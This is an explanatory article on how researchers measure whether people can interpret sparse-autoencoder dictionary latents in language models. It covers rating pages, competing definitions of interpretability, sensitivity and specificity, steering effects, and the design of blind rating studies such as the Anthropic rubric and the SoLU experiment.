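# Measuring human interpretability of dictionary latents

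## What is a dictionary latent, and why ask people to rate it?

A dictionary latent is a direction inside a neural network that a second, smaller network has learned to pick out, in the hope that a person can say what it stands for. Researchers learn thousands or millions of these latents, mostly from language models, because the network's own units are often hard to read. They give a latent a name, such as "Arabic script" or "DNA sequence", and use that name to explain an output, watch for a topic, or change the model's behaviour by turning the latent up or down. These uses assume that the latent has a meaning people can name and that the name is right. Studies ask people to rate latents to test that assumption.

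### Neurons and their mixed responses

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one position in that list, and its number is high on some tokens and near zero on others. The obvious way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the texts on which its number is high and look for what they have in common.

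The inputs that activate a neuron often have nothing in common. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a very small language model, with one layer and 512 neurons, that they had trained at the AI company Anthropic. One of its neurons responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to fetch a web page) and Korean text. Similarly, a neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and call a unit monosemantic if it responds to only one concept.

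The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues explored in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A network in superposition represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. This can work as long as few concepts are present at once, because the combinations then seldom interfere with one another.

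Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses, and polysemantic neurons do not prove it because they can arise in other ways. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a geometric example. Rotating a set of perpendicular concept directions turns the neurons into mixtures of concepts, even though there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Bricken and colleagues give an example from training. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with its own correct answer. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and guesses among three answers in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in two situations, the model always guesses between two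 answers, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) say in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a faithful and readable way of breaking up activations would be useful even if the hypothesis turned out to be false.

### How a sparse autoencoder makes a dictionary

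A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that looks for directions other than the neurons themselves. It learns them from a large stock of activation vectors, 8 billion in the Anthropic work, and rewrites each vector x as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The vector b is the same for every input. Each dᵢ is a direction, a vector of length one with an entry for every neuron. It stays fixed after training. Each fᵢ(x) is an activation, a number that is zero or positive and gives the amount of direction dᵢ in x. A latent is one direction together with its activation on each input. The dictionary is the full set of latents for one place in the model.

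To compute the activations, the SAE subtracts b from x, multiplies the result by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned offset for each latent and sets negative values to zero. Transcoders are similar, but they use a dictionary to reproduce a network block's output from its input, whereas an SAE reproduces the activation vector itself.

One latent in the Anthropic dictionary responds to Arabic script. Its direction combines many neurons, 27 of which have weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The neuron most correlated with this latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is only a small part, so anyone inspecting the model one neuron at a time would have missed the latent.

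When there are more directions than neurons, the equation alone doesn't determine the fᵢ(x), because infinitely many combinations of directions can produce the same x. Sparsity narrows the choice by requiring nearly all the fᵢ(x) to be zero on any given token, so that a handful of latents must account for x. It also helps the person interpreting a latent, because a latent that is rarely active has fewer activations to explain.

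Width is the number of latents in a dictionary, and L0 is the number of them active on an average token. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary of width 4,096, eight times the number of neurons, and went as wide as 131,072. Dictionaries have since grown, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a set that Google released for its Gemma 3 language models, with widths from about 16,000 to 1 million and target L0 values from 10 to 150.

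A latent's activation density is the share of tokens on which it is active. The average density across a dictionary is L0 divided by width. In the Anthropic dictionary, typical densities ran from one token in a thousand to one in a million. Of its 4,096 latents, 168 never fired across 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) recounts that researchers have repeatedly found latents active on more than 10 percent of tokens, or even more than 50 percent. The kinds of latents that raters see may therefore vary greatly with how the experimenter draws the sample.

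Many papers use "feature" both for a latent and for a concept that the model supposedly represents. McDougall and colleagues prefer to call the former a "latent" to keep the two apart. Human studies need this distinction because they test whether a learned direction matches a concept. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), an introduction for newcomers, instead uses "latent" for the whole list of activations.

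### What a rater sees

A direction is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can tell what it means by reading them. Raters instead look at a page of activating examples, which are snippets of text on which the latent is active, with tokens highlighted by how strongly it activates. For an image model, the examples are pictures. The pages that Bricken and colleagues published show a token with four neighbours on either side, and include examples ranging from strong to weak activation.

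The weaker examples matter because a rater who saw only the strongest ones could think a latent is more specific than it is. Where the Arabic latent's activation exceeds 5, 98 percent of the tokens are Arabic script. The figure falls to 81 percent across all tokens on which the latent is active, and to 25 percent where it is barely active, though even 25 percent is far above Arabic script's 0.13 percent share of the training text.

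Many pages also list the output words that the latent promotes. The last step of a language model turns its internal vector into a score for every possible next token. Applying that step to a latent's direction shows roughly which scores the latent raises and lowers. This gives the rater a partly independent check, because SAE training doesn't use the model's outputs. For example, nothing in the training procedure forces a latent that fires on Arabic text to also raise the scores of Arabic characters.

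Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts such pages, has one for latent 20156 in a dictionary for Gemma-2-9B-IT, an earlier Google model. The tokens it promotes most are all forms of one word: "Dashboard", "dashboard", "dashboards", "DASH", with values from just over 1 to 2.17. The tokens it suppresses most, among them "wine", "Bitter" and "EconPapers", have no evident theme, and their values reach only −0.36, so a reader would probably attribute them to noise. The dictionary has 131,072 latents and an average L0 of 121, so the average density is about 0.09 percent. This latent has a density of 0.003 percent, which means it activates on about one token in 33,000.

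This latent has two machine-written labels, "dashboard" and "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code". Only the first covers a car's dashboard. The promoted words cannot show which label is right, because the word is the same in both senses, but a varied set of activating examples might. Much of a rater's work is making small decisions like this about how broad a concept is, and whether examples that do not fit are exceptions or a sign that the explanation is wrong.

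### Why the training loss cannot answer the question

In most of machine learning, developers can tell whether a method works by looking at its loss, the number that training pushes down. The loss for the Anthropic SAE, averaged over all the activation vectors, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstruction is off. The sum of the activations is a charge for using latents, and λ sets the price. Training uses this sum because L0, being a count, gives the optimiser no slope to follow. Later designs enforce sparsity more directly: a TopK SAE keeps only the K largest activations, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero. Under any of these schemes a dictionary does well by copying x accurately with few latents. Whether a person could make sense of the latents does not enter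 into it.

A dictionary can therefore have an excellent loss and still be useless to a reader. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for dictionaries, gives the extreme case of a dictionary with infinite width and an L0 of 1. Such a dictionary could perfectly reconstruct every activation vector the model ever produces by holding a separate latent for each, but it would then be a lookup table. The paper calls the balance of sparsity and accuracy "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE.

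Sparsity can also distort a latent that otherwise looks sensible. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for a particular word that starts with S. On that word, the SAE can save an activation by leaving the general latent off and letting the specific one represent both pieces of information. Researchers call this absorption. Karvonen and colleagues describe how it might leave a "starts with S" latent active on 95 percent of the right tokens and inactive on the other 5 percent for no apparent reason. Absorption improves the loss, and a rater shown only activating examples would not notice it, since the missed words are not among them.

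Two dictionaries can reconstruct activations about equally well even when one contains far more of the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built synthetic activation vectors from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. About 20 directions were active at a time, and some were common while many were rare. They trained four SAE designs on these vectors, giving each the correct width and L0. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. Artificial directions have no meaning to interpret, so this is only indirect evidence about interpretability. Still, if developers can't tell from the loss whether a dictionary contains the right directions, they probably can't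 tell from it whether people will understand them.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric. They added the information needed to describe the dictionary's activations to the information needed to describe the remaining error, expecting the best dictionary to have the smallest total. The total did not generally match how interpretable the latents seemed to them. They concluded that they trusted no metric more than human judgment, and one of them scored a sample of latents and neurons without knowing which was which. Rajamanoharan and colleagues called their measures of sparsity and reconstruction "only imperfect proxies" and used human raters, noting that the field had no agreed way to judge whether a latent is interpretable.

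However, human rating is slow. The Anthropic rater covered 162 latents and neurons. At one minute per latent, rating the whole dictionary that contains the dashboard latent would take one person nearly 2,200 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Neuronpedia lets visitors search more than 50 million latents and other vectors. Most large evaluations therefore replace the human rater with language models, which produce an automated score. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the common version, in which one model writes a label for the latent and a second uses that label to predict whether the latent will fire on new text. The score reflects how often the predictions are right.

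## What does "interpretable" mean in these studies?

An automated score counts a latent as interpretable if a written label helps a language model predict where the latent fires. Other studies count a latent as interpretable if a rater could name it, or merely felt sure of its meaning. In the August 2024 issue of Anthropic's informal research notes, *Circuits Updates*, Lindsey, Cunningham and Conerly called interpretability "a nebulous concept" and warned that their tests measured only one notion of it.

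Six working definitions of "interpretable" recur in this literature. A latent can meet one definition and fail another, so two studies that both report interpretable latents may have found latents with different properties.

### One latent under six definitions

A hypothetical latent fires on the word "the" in mathematical prose. Bricken and colleagues found similar real latents, with hundreds for "the", including separate ones for physics and mathematics. In a sample of text with 1,000 uses of "the" in mathematical prose, the hypothetical latent fires on 500 of them and on nothing else, and nobody can find what separates those 500 from the rest. When active, it raises the scores of words such as "theorem" and "matrix".

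| A latent is interpretable if... | The invented latent | What the definition leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| a rater can state an explanation | passes | whether the explanation holds for text the rater has not seen |
| a rater can tell activating from non-activating inputs | passes with random text, fails with mathematical text | what the pattern is, if the rater uses no words |
| the activating examples share one theme | passes | texts on the same theme where the latent is silent |
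| the explanation is specific | passes | how often the latent fires when the explanation applies |
| its effect on the output fits the explanation | passes if related words count, fails if the output must express the same concept | how reliably the latent fires |
| the rater feels confident | passes | whether the rater is right |

Anyone who sees a page of this latent's activating examples will soon describe it as "the word 'the' in mathematical prose". But people can explain almost anything if the explanation can be a list. For a neuron that fires on Korean text and HTTP requests, "Korean text or HTTP requests" is true of every example. Requiring a single theme rules out such lists. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which presents a method for generating explanations, uses a language model to judge latents and instructs it to give a low score when an explanation combines different meanings, even if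 every example matches one of them.

"Specific" can mean that an explanation is narrow or that it matches the text on which the latent fires. "Mathematics" is true of all 500 activations, but it is not specific in the first sense because it also covers many words on which the latent never fires. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used the second sense. They rated explanations of latents from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet on a scale from 0, for an irrelevant explanation, to 3, for one that cleanly identifies the activating text. The invented latent does well in both senses, because a rater who sees only activating examples cannot count the 500 uses it misses.

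Asking raters to tell activating from non-activating inputs could expose the gap, but only if the non-activating inputs include mathematical uses of "the" that the latent missed. The score depends on how many are included, even when the rater's understanding of the latent stays the same. Suppose a rater sorts 50 activating and 50 non-activating snippets. If the non-activating ones are random web text, hardly any contain a mathematical "the", and the rater gets nearly all 100 right. If all of them are mathematical uses that the latent missed, the rater says "active" every time and gets 50 right, which is chance level. With half of each, the score is about 75.

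Lindsey and colleagues found that latents often fired on one text but not another when their interpretation fitted both equally well, such as a "flower" latent that is active on a description of one flower but not of another. They think that either the latent does not match a concept precisely or the interpretation is not precise enough. To test for this, their language model, Claude, writes a sentence that contains a concept and a second sentence that is as similar as possible without it. The test uses latents that fire on only one of the two. Claude then sees other examples that activate the latent and has to choose which of the two sentences also activates it.

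Whether a latent counts as interpretable also depends on the threshold. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts the structure of biological molecules, counts a latent as interpretable if the evaluator picks the odd item out of five at least half the time. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time. The released code also flags latents that beat guessing at p < 0.05, and 61 of 141 do. Each latent had between 24 and 54 trials, and nine correct answers out of 24 are enough to meet this weaker criterion. Beating chance shows that a latent has some pattern, but the evaluator may still understand it poorly.

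Confidence is the easiest quality to measure, but it is the least informative about the latent. Even a careful rater may be certain about the invented latent after seeing 20 consistent examples and still be wrong about half of the new cases.

Some studies combine several definitions in one number. Bricken and colleagues' rubric adds up ratings of confidence, consistency, output effects and specificity, so two latents can reach the same total for different reasons. *FADE* (2025) reports four measures separately and warns that methods relying on one metric often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. One of its measures, clarity, tests whether a description is good enough to generate new text that activates the latent. Another, faithfulness, tests whether the description matches what the model writes when someone amplifies the latent. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders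 with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) match latents to concepts that people have already annotated, so they need no new raters.

### Does the meaning have to fit into words?

Most scoring methods begin with a written explanation, usually a single sentence, and so assume that an interpretable latent has a meaning that someone can state briefly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reject this assumption in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They call a latent interpretable if a person can "intuitively" understand its meaning, without having to state it, and thereby distinguish activating from non-activating examples.

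One argument for their view is that writing an explanation adds a source of error. A good latent gets a low score if its explanation is poor, and the score also depends on how the researchers prompted the model that wrote the explanation. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) encountered this problem in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, where they asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given latent. Adding an automated description to the activating examples made the new texts less likely to activate it. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to descriptions that were too general.

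People can also recognise patterns that they would struggle to describe, such as an author's style. Paulo and Belrose tested themselves on 56 latents by picking the non-activating text out of five, without an explanation. They were right 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

People need words for most uses of latents. Someone who recognises a latent's examples but cannot describe them cannot tell a colleague what to search for or say in an audit what the model was responding to. A written explanation can also be tested on text that nobody has checked yet. If a latent is explained as "the" in mathematical prose, it should fire on "the" in a geometry textbook, and if it does not, the explanation is wrong.

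Raters can also succeed at recognition for shallow reasons. A rater who sees four snippets of computer code and one of English prose will choose the prose as the odd one out, whether the latent stands for code in general or for one kind of programming error. A correct choice on that trial is therefore weak evidence that the rater has understood the latent. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) explains latents in a structured language instead of free prose, which may remove some of the vagueness that Tian and colleagues noticed.

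The two approaches agree to some extent. On the same 56 latents, Paulo and Belrose correlated human accuracy with two explanation-based scores. The correlation was 0.69 when the judge decided whether a highlighted token activated the latent, and 0.50 when the judge decided whether anything in the text did. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the humans saw only 10 to 20 sets of texts per latent. Even so, these correlations are too low for one kind of score to replace the other.

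Recognition seems better for comparing dictionaries, because a badly written label cannot lower a latent's score. Anyone who relies on a latent's label also needs to test that label. Neither approach reveals the fault in the invented latent unless the test includes cases where the latent should have fired but did not.

### Two directions of prediction

A claim that a latent stands for a concept makes two predictions. If the latent fires, the concept should be present, and if the concept is present, the latent should fire. In the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Turner, Jermyn and Batson define a measure for each:

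specificity = P(concept present | latent fires)

sensitivity = P(latent fires | concept present)

The invented latent has a specificity of 500/500, or 1, and a sensitivity of 500/1,000, or 0.5. Machine learning researchers usually call these precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" instead means how often a test is negative in people without the disease.

A page of activating examples gives evidence only about a latent's specificity, which is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to use the latent as an alarm. If a "harmful requests" latent has perfect specificity but a sensitivity of 0.5, every alert is correct, but the latent misses half of the harmful requests.

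Specificity is also much easier to measure. Templeton and colleagues had a language model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, and it judged the strong activations to be highly consistent with the explanations. They had more difficulty with sensitivity, because measuring it requires an unbiased sample of texts that contain the concept, including texts on which the latent does not fire, and such a sample is hard to generate. As a basic check, they confirmed that their Golden Gate Bridge latent fired on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

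Turner and colleagues tried to get a fair sample by filtering ordinary text. They had Claude rate 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens each for relevance to the same four concepts, on a scale from 0 to 10. The bridge appeared too rarely to yield enough data. The other three latents, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions, did not fire on most of the snippets that contained their concept, even highly relevant ones. For example, the brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in a passage about why nerve fibres fail to grow through scar tissue.

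The dictionary may still have captured the concept. On some of the snippets where the brain sciences latent did not fire, the researchers found another latent that fired close to the word "brain". Several latents may each cover part of a broad topic. The label "brain sciences" would then be too broad, and the latent could reliably detect something narrower. Turner and colleagues could not explain all the gaps this way, and they advised caution in describing a latent as if it fully represented a concept.

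### Measuring sensitivity without a label

When a latent has low sensitivity to a labelled concept, the problem may be the latent or the label. Tian and colleagues designed their study to avoid this ambiguity by not using labels.

For each latent, they searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 activating examples, 10 from among the strongest and 5 from a sample that favoured stronger activations. Each example consisted of the activating token with 10 tokens on either side. They gave the examples to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked for 10 new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The new texts seldom copied long stretches of the examples. When a new text was paired with an example, the two shared five or more consecutive tokens in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 3.7 percent when two examples were paired.

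The main analysis used a dictionary of about 1 million latents for Google's Gemma 2 2B model. The researchers drew 10,000 latents at random, then removed those with fewer than 15 activating examples and those that often failed to fire on their own shortened examples, which left 2,061. Most of these had high sensitivity, but scores covered the whole range. Sensitivity correlated at only 0.24 with the automated interpretability score, so the two measure largely different things.

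In the dictionary Tian and colleagues studied, some latents are as unreliable as the invented one, but they are a small minority of those that passed the filters and scored well. Of the 1,347 latents with an automated score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and only 23 (1.7 percent) fired on a fifth or fewer. The measurement is also noisy because each latent was tested on only ten texts. If a latent's true sensitivity is 0.7 and the texts are independent, it will still fire on five or fewer of them about 15 percent of the time. These results suggest a more modest wording than the paper's conclusion that many interpretable latents have poor sensitivity.

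If a latent does not activate on a generated text, that counts against the latent only if the text resembles its activating examples. To check this resemblance, human annotators made 102 blind judgments, all on latents with high automated scores. For each judgment, they saw several activating examples and one further text, which they rated as indistinguishable from the examples, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. Of the texts they rated, 62 were generated texts that had not activated the latent, 24 were real activating examples and 16 were written for a different latent.

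The annotators rated 79 percent of the silent texts as indistinguishable, compared with 83 percent of the real examples. They rated only one of the 62 silent texts as unrelated, and they placed all 16 texts written for other latents in the two lowest categories. This is good evidence that the generated texts were usually fair tests, but weaker evidence that they were as good as real examples. With only 24 real examples, the true figure for those could be anywhere from about 64 to 93 percent. Authors were also among the annotators, and people new to the task might apply the categories differently.

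Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries of about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about 1 million. However, the filters removed 51 percent of latents at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger, so the averages cover a smaller share of the larger dictionaries. Sensitivity also fell with width in all seven SAE designs that the researchers tested on smaller dictionaries. Absorption is one possible cause of the decline.

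In a later study, *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point to another cause. Instead of using new texts, they tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. They trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, a small language model. For latents with a frequency between 0.5 and 5 percent, which they call rare, average sensitivity fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as K rose from 32 to 128. Changing the width changed sensitivity by only about two percentage points. Their explanation is that many rare latents only just make it into the top K, so a small change in wording can let other latents displace them. Latents nearest the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest from it.

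This is not fully consistent with the results of Tian and colleagues, who found higher average sensitivity in dictionaries with more active latents. The two studies used different models, dictionaries and samples of latents. A paraphrase is also a stricter test than a new text of the same kind. It may replace "the matrix" with "every such matrix", and a latent for the word "the" should then not activate. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some rare latents may correctly respond to wording, so part of the loss they measured may not be a fault.

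### Effects on the output

A latent also changes what the model writes, and an explanation of the inputs that activate it need not describe that change. Templeton and colleagues therefore treated influence on behaviour as a separate claim and tested it by steering, which means setting a latent's activation artificially high or low while the model runs. When they set the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Steering a latent that fires on errors in code made the model produce an error message for correct code. Both effects fitted explanations that the researchers had based on inputs alone.

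These were selected examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied a broader sample from Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, a language-model agent wrote one description of the inputs that activate it and another of the words it promotes. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 latents. For 70.7 percent of those 215, the two descriptions did not express the same concept. For example, one latent fires on "tourism" and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another fires on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

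The figure depends on a strict reading of "the same concept". In 63.7 percent of cases the input and output concepts were different but clearly linked, as with tourism and Malibu, and only 7 percent had no established link. Liu and colleagues count a latent that fires on legal citations and promotes "enacted" and "statutes" as a change of concept, although many raters would say the effect fits. The team would probably classify the invented latent the same way, since it fires on "the" and promotes "theorem". Researchers who rate output effects therefore have to specify whether a related concept counts as a match.

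A high interpretability score does not make a dictionary useful. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 90 dictionaries and found a rank correlation of only about 0.30 between the dictionaries' automated interpretability scores and how well their latents steered the model. The correlation vanished when the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token.

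## How does a blind rating study work?

In a blind rating study, people score latents without knowing which dictionary they came from, or whether they are latents at all. The rubric mentioned above, which adds up confidence, consistency, output effects and specificity, comes from a blind study in which Bricken and colleagues compared latents with neurons. Later studies of dictionaries have followed similar designs.

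### Choosing units and examples

The latents came from the team's main dictionary, and the neurons came from the layer whose activations it reconstructs. The team excluded latents that never or almost never fire. A single annotator, Adam Jermyn, then scored a random set of latents and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn was an author of the paper and wrote the rubric with one other person.

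The team saw a weakness in its earlier work, which had relied mostly on the examples that activate a unit most strongly. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 10 on Korean text but only 6 on HTTP requests. Its 20 strongest examples may all be Korean, and a rater who sees only those will think the neuron is monosemantic. A plain random sample of activating examples would instead include few strong ones, because most units fire weakly much more often than strongly.

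The team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 intervals of equal width and drew examples evenly from them. If the maximum is 11, the first interval covers activations from 0 to 1, the second from 1 to 2, and so on. Jermyn formed one interpretation of each unit from all the intervals, then scored intervals separately against it.

This work is slow, and the sample was small. Jermyn scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, an average of about 2.5 of the 11 intervals for each unit. Intervals from the same unit share an interpretation, so the 412 scores carry less information than scores for 412 different units would.

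### Scoring a latent line by line

In an invented example, a latent fires on units of measurement in recipes, such as "cup" and "grams". The words it promotes most are "flour", "sugar" and "butter". It also promotes a few unrelated words, such as "Senate", but much more weakly. In the latent's weakest interval, fewer than half of the highlighted tokens come from recipes, and the rest come from instructions for chemistry experiments. The table gives one reasonable set of marks for its strongest and weakest intervals.

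| Step | What the rater does | Range | Strongest interval | Weakest interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | forms an interpretation from the promoted words and the examples in all intervals | no points | "units of measurement in recipes" | the same |
| 2 | rates confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | rates how well the highlighted tokens fit it | 0–5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | rates how well the promoted words fit it | 0–3 | 2 | 2 |
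| 5 | adds a point if some promoted words do not fit, but the size of their effects sets them apart from those that do | 0–1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | rates how specific the interpretation is | 0–3 | 3 | 3 |
| | Total | 0–14 | 14 | 11 |

The maximum total is 14, although the ranges add up to 15. A rater can award the point in step 5 only if some promoted words do not fit, which rules out the full 3 points in step 4, so the two steps together are worth at most 3. The invented latent earns all 3 despite its unrelated words, so even a latent with a total of 14 may have flaws.

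Only step 3 concerns the tokens in a particular interval. If the rater gives the other steps the same marks throughout, the invented latent has 9 points in every interval before step 3 is counted. Bricken and colleagues considered a unit "quite interpretable" if it scored above 8, a threshold they described as very subjective. An interval could therefore pass even if none of its highlighted tokens fitted the interpretation. This makes the mark for step 3 more useful than the total for judging weak activations.

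The promoted words are also a less independent check than they could be, because a rater following this rubric sees them before settling on an interpretation and can choose one that fits them. Hiding the words until step 4 would make a match more convincing.

No step of the study examines text on which the unit is inactive, so the latent from the previous section that fails to activate on half of the mathematical uses of "the" could also score 14.

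### What the scores showed

The median score was 12 for latent intervals and 0 for neurons. A score of 12 is only two points below the maximum, so the rater must have had a fairly confident and specific interpretation that fit both the text and the promoted words.

The rubric has no negative scores, so a median of 0 means at least half of the neuron scores were 0. A rater with even a doubtful interpretation would normally give at least one point, perhaps because a few tokens fit. Bricken and colleagues therefore take the zero to mean that Jermyn could not form any hypothesis about what the median neuron represents.

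These neurons may still do something useful. For example, a neuron that responds to Korean text, citations and HTTP requests may help the model with all three. If Jermyn had accepted that list as an interpretation, the neuron could have earned points for consistency. The rubric does not forbid such lists, but the many zeros suggest that Jermyn did not accept them. A neuron with three clear concepts could therefore get the same zero as a neuron with no pattern at all.

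Latents matched their interpretations less well at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some of the learned directions may be slightly wrong and so overlap a little with neighbouring concepts. Text about those concepts would then activate the latent weakly. In this one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so weak activations affect it little. They matter more to someone who uses the latent as an alarm and responds whenever it fires.

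With only one rater, we can't tell how much another person's scores would have differed. But a gap of 12 points on a 14-point scale is too large to be explained by one person's habits, and latents also scored better in two automated tests in the same paper. The blind comparison did not include the random controls, which were latents from a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The team examined those separately.

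### An earlier study of neurons

The year before, some of the same researchers had tried to make neurons themselves easier to understand. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, which is the formula a layer applies to its neurons' values. Their version, SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, with most of the total going to the largest numbers. Multiplying each number by its share shrinks small values much more than large ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. The researchers hoped this would encourage the model to give each concept its own neuron.

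Some of the researchers who ran the study rated neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with tokens highlighted in darker or lighter red according to activation. They had one to two minutes per neuron and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. The neurons came in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one belonged to.

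The study covered five model sizes. It sampled 60 neurons from each SoLU model, 60 from each ordinary counterpart and 60 from a control model, 660 in total. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the raters found about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, compared with about 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest models, with 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 percent. With only 60 neurons from each model, chance could easily produce a 9-point gap. Elhage and colleagues also suggest that large models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which raters are less likely to recognise within two minutes.

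The control model used the SoLU models' extra normalisation step but not SoLU itself. It scored about halfway between the other two, so SoLU may not be responsible for the whole gain.

The researchers cautioned that a quick look can suggest a rule that later turns out to be wrong, or miss one that is right. As an example of proper verification, they cited two whole papers that other researchers had devoted to a handful of curve-detecting neurons in a vision model. They also noted that their raters saw no negative examples, except by accident within a snippet.

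After publication, the SoLU researchers became more pessimistic about the measure, because a neuron that is monosemantic when strongly active may not be monosemantic when weakly active. This is a particular problem for SoLU, which shrinks the activations of a concept spread over many neurons but then applies a normalisation step that can scale all the activations back up. The concept can therefore still influence the model through weak activations that never appear among the top examples. As a result, a SoLU model can do better on this test even though its neurons remain polysemantic.

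The 2023 study dealt with this problem by drawing examples from the full range of activations. It also replaced the yes-or-no answer with points and included the promoted words. However, it had only one annotator, and the SoLU study shows why more are useful. All three annotators in that study judged about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, but for ordinary neurons two of them gave a figure of about 40 percent and the third about 20 percent. The estimated benefit of SoLU was therefore twice as large for the third annotator as for the others. When they discussed the results after unblinding, the third annotator seemed to have applied a stricter standard and been less willing to ignore small activations.

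### Scales and explanations

Any blind rating study needs a scale, and many use only "Yes", "Maybe" and "No" to record whether a latent is interpretable. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), a study of image models, used these options for both latents and neurons. They are quick to apply, so raters can cover more units, but each rater has to decide how interpretable a latent must be to count as a "Yes". The 80 percent rule in the SoLU study was meant to narrow that choice, but the annotators' standards still differed.

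A rubric shows where a latent lost points, so two raters who disagree can find out whether they differ about the tokens or about specificity. It takes longer to use, and its weights, such as 5 points for matching tokens and 3 for specificity, are a matter of judgment. With either kind of scale, researchers can limit the effect of a strict rater by giving every rater the same mix of units. A strict rater then lowers the scores of all the groups, although, as with SoLU, not necessarily by the same amount.

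Raters form an interpretation in step 1, before they score the latent, so that they have something definite to compare the tokens with. If the score came first, a rater could give a latent a high mark because the page looks orderly, then find words to justify it. The rater could also change the explanation from one example to the next so that nothing counted as an exception. Interpreting first prevents this, but a rater may cling to a first idea and read doubtful examples in its favour.

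Even an explanation formed in advance fits the examples partly because the rater derived it from them. One remedy is to test whether the explanation is useful to someone who has not seen those examples. In the human evaluation for *SAEExplainer* (2026), a method for generating explanations, annotators read an explanation and two texts with similar meanings, then had to pick the one text that activated the latent. With explanations from the new method, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 latents out of 50, compared with 25 expected from guessing.

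### What to hide from raters

Raters get tired as they work, and they learn what a good latent looks like. If someone rates all the neurons in the morning and all the latents in the afternoon, the results will mix these changes with any real difference between neurons and latents. Ratings also depend on what the rater has just seen, so an average latent may look excellent after ten confusing neurons. Random order spreads these effects over both groups but doesn't remove them, so individual scores stay noisy.

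In a model with many layers, raters should not know which layer a unit comes from, or which site within the layer. Elhage and colleagues observed that neurons in early layers often piece together words that the model receives in fragments, while those in middle layers often represent abstract ideas. A rater who knows this may look for a word fragment in an early layer and accept the first one that fits. The human study of Gated SAEs hid the dictionary, site and layer. However, because of a debugging problem, raters saw some of the dictionaries separately and knew which site those came from. The Anthropic study had only one layer and one site, so it did not need to hide either.

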